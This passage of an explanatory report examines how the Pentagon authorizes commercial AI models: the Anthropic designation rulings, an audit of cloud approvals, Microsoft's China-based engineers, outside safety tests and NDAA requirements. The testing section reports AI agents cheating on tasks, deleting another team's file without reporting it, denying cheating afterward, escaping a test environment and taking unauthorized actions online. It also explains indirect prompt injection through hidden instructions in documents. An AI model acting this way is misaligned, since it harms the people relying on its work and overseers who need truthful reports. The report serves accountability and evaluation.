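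Two courts have reached different results because the government designated Anthropic under two laws. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled one designation unlawful. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim" and notes how far the government's actions had gone, including a ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

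On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. It held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

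Anthropic says the designation now covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. Other federal agencies may still use Claude, and defense contractors may use it in their other work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Morse bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

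Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept replacing Claude. Michael said on September 10 that the transition on classified systems was about 90% complete and would finish by the end of the month. He said Maven had switched months earlier. The CIO's 180-day deadline had passed on September 2, so the work was slightly late if that deadline still applied.

Accounts of the replacements differ. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Another official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, so the comparison reflects the limits of the portal as well as the quality of the models. The complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with the department's claim in May that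 users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them on the portal, unless the official meant more capable agents.

### Gaps in the public evidence

Most of these dates and levels come from companies that sell the services or from a department that wants to show fast progress. Outsiders can't easily check them. Google, for example, says it isn't allowed to share its Pentagon authorization package and that only DISA can provide it. DISA's list of authorized services can't confirm the status of individual models either, because it lists whole offerings, such as Microsoft's Azure clouds, and not the models inside them.

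The department describes the tools on GenAI.mil as "certified" or "accredited" at IL5 without saying who approved them or in what form. DISA may have granted ChatGPT Mil its own provisional authorization, or the product may rely on the authorization of the cloud that hosts it. The type of authorization determines which parts of the product an assessor had to test.

The Anthropic case is better documented because the lawsuits made the government file its reasons in court, so the public knows more about why the Pentagon removed Claude than about how anyone tested Claude or its replacements before approving them for classified work.

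## What audits, investigations and model tests show about the limits of authorization

Authorization files rarely become public, but outsiders have examined parts of the process. The Pentagon's Inspector General audited the officials who accept the risk of using a cloud service, and reporters investigated what Microsoft had told the department about its staff. Independent testers have measured how AI models behave.

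### The Inspector General's audit

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) examined whether officials had considered a cloud service's known risks before allowing its use. The auditors selected five Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps systems that ran on three commercial cloud services at IL4 and IL5.

All three cloud services had the right FedRAMP and Pentagon authorizations, but none of the five authorizing officials responsible for the second step, the ATO, had reviewed all the required documents, either before granting it or in the periodic checks afterward. All five believed that FedRAMP and DISA had already dealt with the risks. The Army's official did not know about the requirement, and the Marine Corps' official never asked for the documents. The Navy's official relied on scans of the Navy's own system, which would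 not reveal weaknesses in the underlying cloud service.

The unread documents listed significant vulnerabilities that the providers had not fixed. Some could have let an attacker get around user authentication or gain extra privileges.

The officials' reasoning is understandable, since a shared authorization is meant to avoid repeated work. But the cloud security guide calls for them only to weigh the results for their own system, which DISA cannot do for them. DISA's process covers the risk of connecting a service to Pentagon networks, and the auditors wrote that it "does not fully address the mission risk".

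The Inspector General recommended that the armed services reevaluate all five ATOs. The Army agreed and promised to finish by April 30, 2023. The Navy Department agreed to improve its document reviews but saw no need for a separate reevaluation of the Navy's system. The Air Force said it would update its guidance but did not say whether it would reevaluate its two systems. Of the audit's six recommendations, the Inspector General still lists only the Air Force recommendation as open, so the department has presumably satisfied the Inspector General on the other five.

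Two other replies show how the department divides responsibility. The DoD CIO agreed to stress the importance of the guide, but suggested that existing contract clauses already met the recommendation. The auditors disagreed because those clauses bind companies, while the officials who had skipped the documents worked for the military. Two of the five contracts had also lacked the clauses until the auditors pointed this out. The auditors also wanted DISA to help make providers fix certain vulnerabilities or explain why the risk was low. DISA partly agreed, but said such vulnerabilities did not always endanger the service or its data.

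The auditors did not choose the five systems at random, so the result cannot show how common the problem was, although they suspected it was systemic. The security reports they examined were from 2019 to 2021, before the Pentagon authorized the AI services it uses now. For those services, the finding matters most under an enterprise ATO, where many components rely on one official's review. If that official does not read the documents, perhaps nobody outside DISA will consider what the risks mean for the people using the service.

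### Microsoft's engineers in China

The officials in the audit had not read the security documents. In 2025, reporters found a practice that Microsoft had left out of them.

The news organization ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's computer systems. US citizens with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervised the work. The escorts often lacked the technical skill to police engineers who knew far more than they did, and some were former military personnel with little coding experience.

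Microsoft's escort system grew out of the Pentagon's staff rules. According to ProPublica, the company developed it to satisfy defense officials who were concerned about its foreign employees. The rules start at IL4 and are much stricter at IL6, so the escorts most likely worked on IL4 and IL5 systems. A cleared American was formally in charge of each job, but escorts could not tell whether an engineer's work was harmful if they did not understand it.

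It is unclear how much the Pentagon knew. Microsoft says it disclosed the arrangement to the government. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the department, and it did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. ProPublica later reported that Pentagon officials under three presidents had not noticed the arrangement. The officials who first raised concerns evidently knew that Microsoft had foreign staff, but they may not have known about China, and their successors may not have known about the foreign staff. If DISA's reviewers relied on the plan, they could have followed every step of the process and still missed the arrangement.

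After the story became public, Hegseth wrote on X that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access Pentagon systems, and Microsoft announced in July that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work. Hegseth ordered an audit in August. In September, according to ProPublica, the department banned cloud vendors from using China-based personnel on its systems and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers.

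The second of those rules implies that foreign engineers outside China may still do some maintenance, so the September changes were narrower than Hegseth's statement. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether engineers in other countries would take over, or whether it would keep using escorts, but it confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for civilian agencies. DISA's June 2026 rules on background investigations go further, because they cover all of a provider's staff with access to the systems.

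Congress also passed provisions in December 2025 that restrict purchases from, or certain dealings with, entities in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

ProPublica documented an opportunity for espionage but did not prove that anyone stole data. The case still matters for AI because DISA had approved Azure OpenAI within Microsoft's government cloud by September 2024, about ten months before Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China to support Pentagon systems. If those engineers were helping to maintain that cloud at the time, OpenAI's models inherited the weakness along with the authorization.

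### How the models behave

Authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance, so an authorization gives little information about how often a model makes mistakes, obeys hostile instructions or takes unsafe actions.

Outside tests suggest that models differ widely. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running commands or deleting files, cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without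 reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. The two highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI, Google and xAI all have products on GenAI.mil at IL5, so the developers of the models that cheated least and most have the same level of approval.

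Gray Swan also tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, an adversary might hide instructions in a document that a military analyst later asks a chatbot to summarize. The cloud's network defenses may not help, because an authorized user has brought the document inside.

The best Gemini 4 model had a 2.3% chance of falling for at least one of 15 such attacks, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. NVIDIA is one of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements on classified networks, but the Pentagon will not necessarily use that model. Google had some of the strongest results on this test and the weakest on cheating, so a good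 score for one kind of safety does not reliably predict a good score for another.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior when it tested models' hacking skills. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. Every model it checked tried to cheat without being prompted to. The rates included 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4 across 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked afterward. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI model it used to search for cheating could have missed cases. Its rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and models were different.

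The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published an explanation of how AI models cheat on evaluations.

Some of this behavior threatens the security boundary. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, described a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online. The cloud rules mainly aim to keep outsiders and untrustworthy staff away from data, but an agent like these would already be inside that boundary.

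Secure hosting can still limit the damage. Access controls determine which files an agent can delete, and the isolation of an IL6 environment makes it harder for the agent to reach outside websites. But the same agent could delete the wrong files on a classified network, and secure hosting doesn't make its answers more accurate.

The tests also have limits. Gray Swan may not have tested the versions the Pentagon runs. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra is from November 17, eleven weeks after ChatGPT Mil went live, so the military product probably launched with an older model. The Pentagon's versions may also have different instructions, tools and safeguards. The margins of error are wide, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A model's cheating rate on these tasks may not predict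 how accurately it summarizes an intelligence report.

The best evidence would be tests of the Pentagon's own versions of commercial AI models on military tasks. The department may have run such tests, but critics in Congress say it has released few details.

### The dispute over safeguards

On July 6, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the May agreements. Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details about its testing and safeguards. She asked what internal tests it used to compare "the accuracy and soundness of models" from different providers, and how it checked AI-generated targeting information. She also requested the full contract terms for all eight companies and asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. She asked for answers by July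 20.

Warren also objected to how the department measured success. When the department announced the agreements, it cited the number of people using its AI tools and the number of prompts they had written. Those figures show that the tools are popular but don't measure their accuracy.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in remarks that Warren quotes that the agreements would help troops "maintain an unfair advantage and achieve absolute decision superiority". He and the department also want contracts that allow all lawful uses, and several suppliers so that the department doesn't depend on one company. Warren argues that the law permits too much. She writes that no statute bans lethal autonomous weapons and that the department buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information. She also suspects that the department is using the new suppliers to pressure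 Anthropic into dropping its limits.

Whether the military should use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons is a policy question that a more accurate model would not settle, so that part of the dispute has little to do with authorization. Warren's question about testing is more relevant, and it bears on Michael's argument for several vendors. Having several models lets the Pentagon drop one that performs badly. But if cheating rates range from under 1% to over 60%, adding vendors can also bring in worse models unless someone compares them first.

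There is a reasonable case for keeping hosting approval separate from model testing. DISA cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose chatbot, and a test result may be out of date when the next version arrives. A mission owner knows the job and can better judge whether a model is good enough for it. But this division works only if the mission owner checks, and the officials in the 2023 audit did not, because they thought an earlier approval was enough.

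### What Congress has required

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, adds requirements that apply to AI in particular. It gives the Pentagon these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models | 1533 |
| June 16, 2026 | Adopt a department-wide AI security policy | 1512 |
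| June 16, 2026 | Update Congress on security requirements for AI contractors | 1513 |
| August 31, 2026 | Report to Congress on its AI security practices and their gaps | 1512 |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish a standard framework for assessing models | 1533 |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess its major AI systems | 1533 |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a policy on threats such as prompt injection, tampering with models, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The policy must include standards for testing and monitoring AI systems. Because these standards are meant to protect the systems from corruption and manipulation, a model that often gives wrong answers without outside interference could still pass.

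Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and impose it on contractors that develop, deploy, store or host that AI. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) explains that the requirements are to be added to both the defense purchasing rules and the department's program for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. But the Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development, and the section sets no date for finishing the framework. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to favor speed because Hegseth declared in his January memo that "speed wins".

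Section 1533 comes closest to requiring a test of the model itself. Its framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and principles for ethical use, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Congress set no minimum level of performance, so the Pentagon will decide what level is acceptable.

Basumallik and colleagues worry that the schedule is too slow because developers release new models many times a year. They also cite a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, that gave Hegseth 120 days to update purchasing procedures so that the department could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the assessment framework is due.

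The mandatory assessments cover only systems in operational use with at least 500 users a year within the department. GenAI.mil, with about 1.7 million users, qualifies, but a targeting tool for a few dozen analysts might not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems, with the most serious consequences, could have few users.
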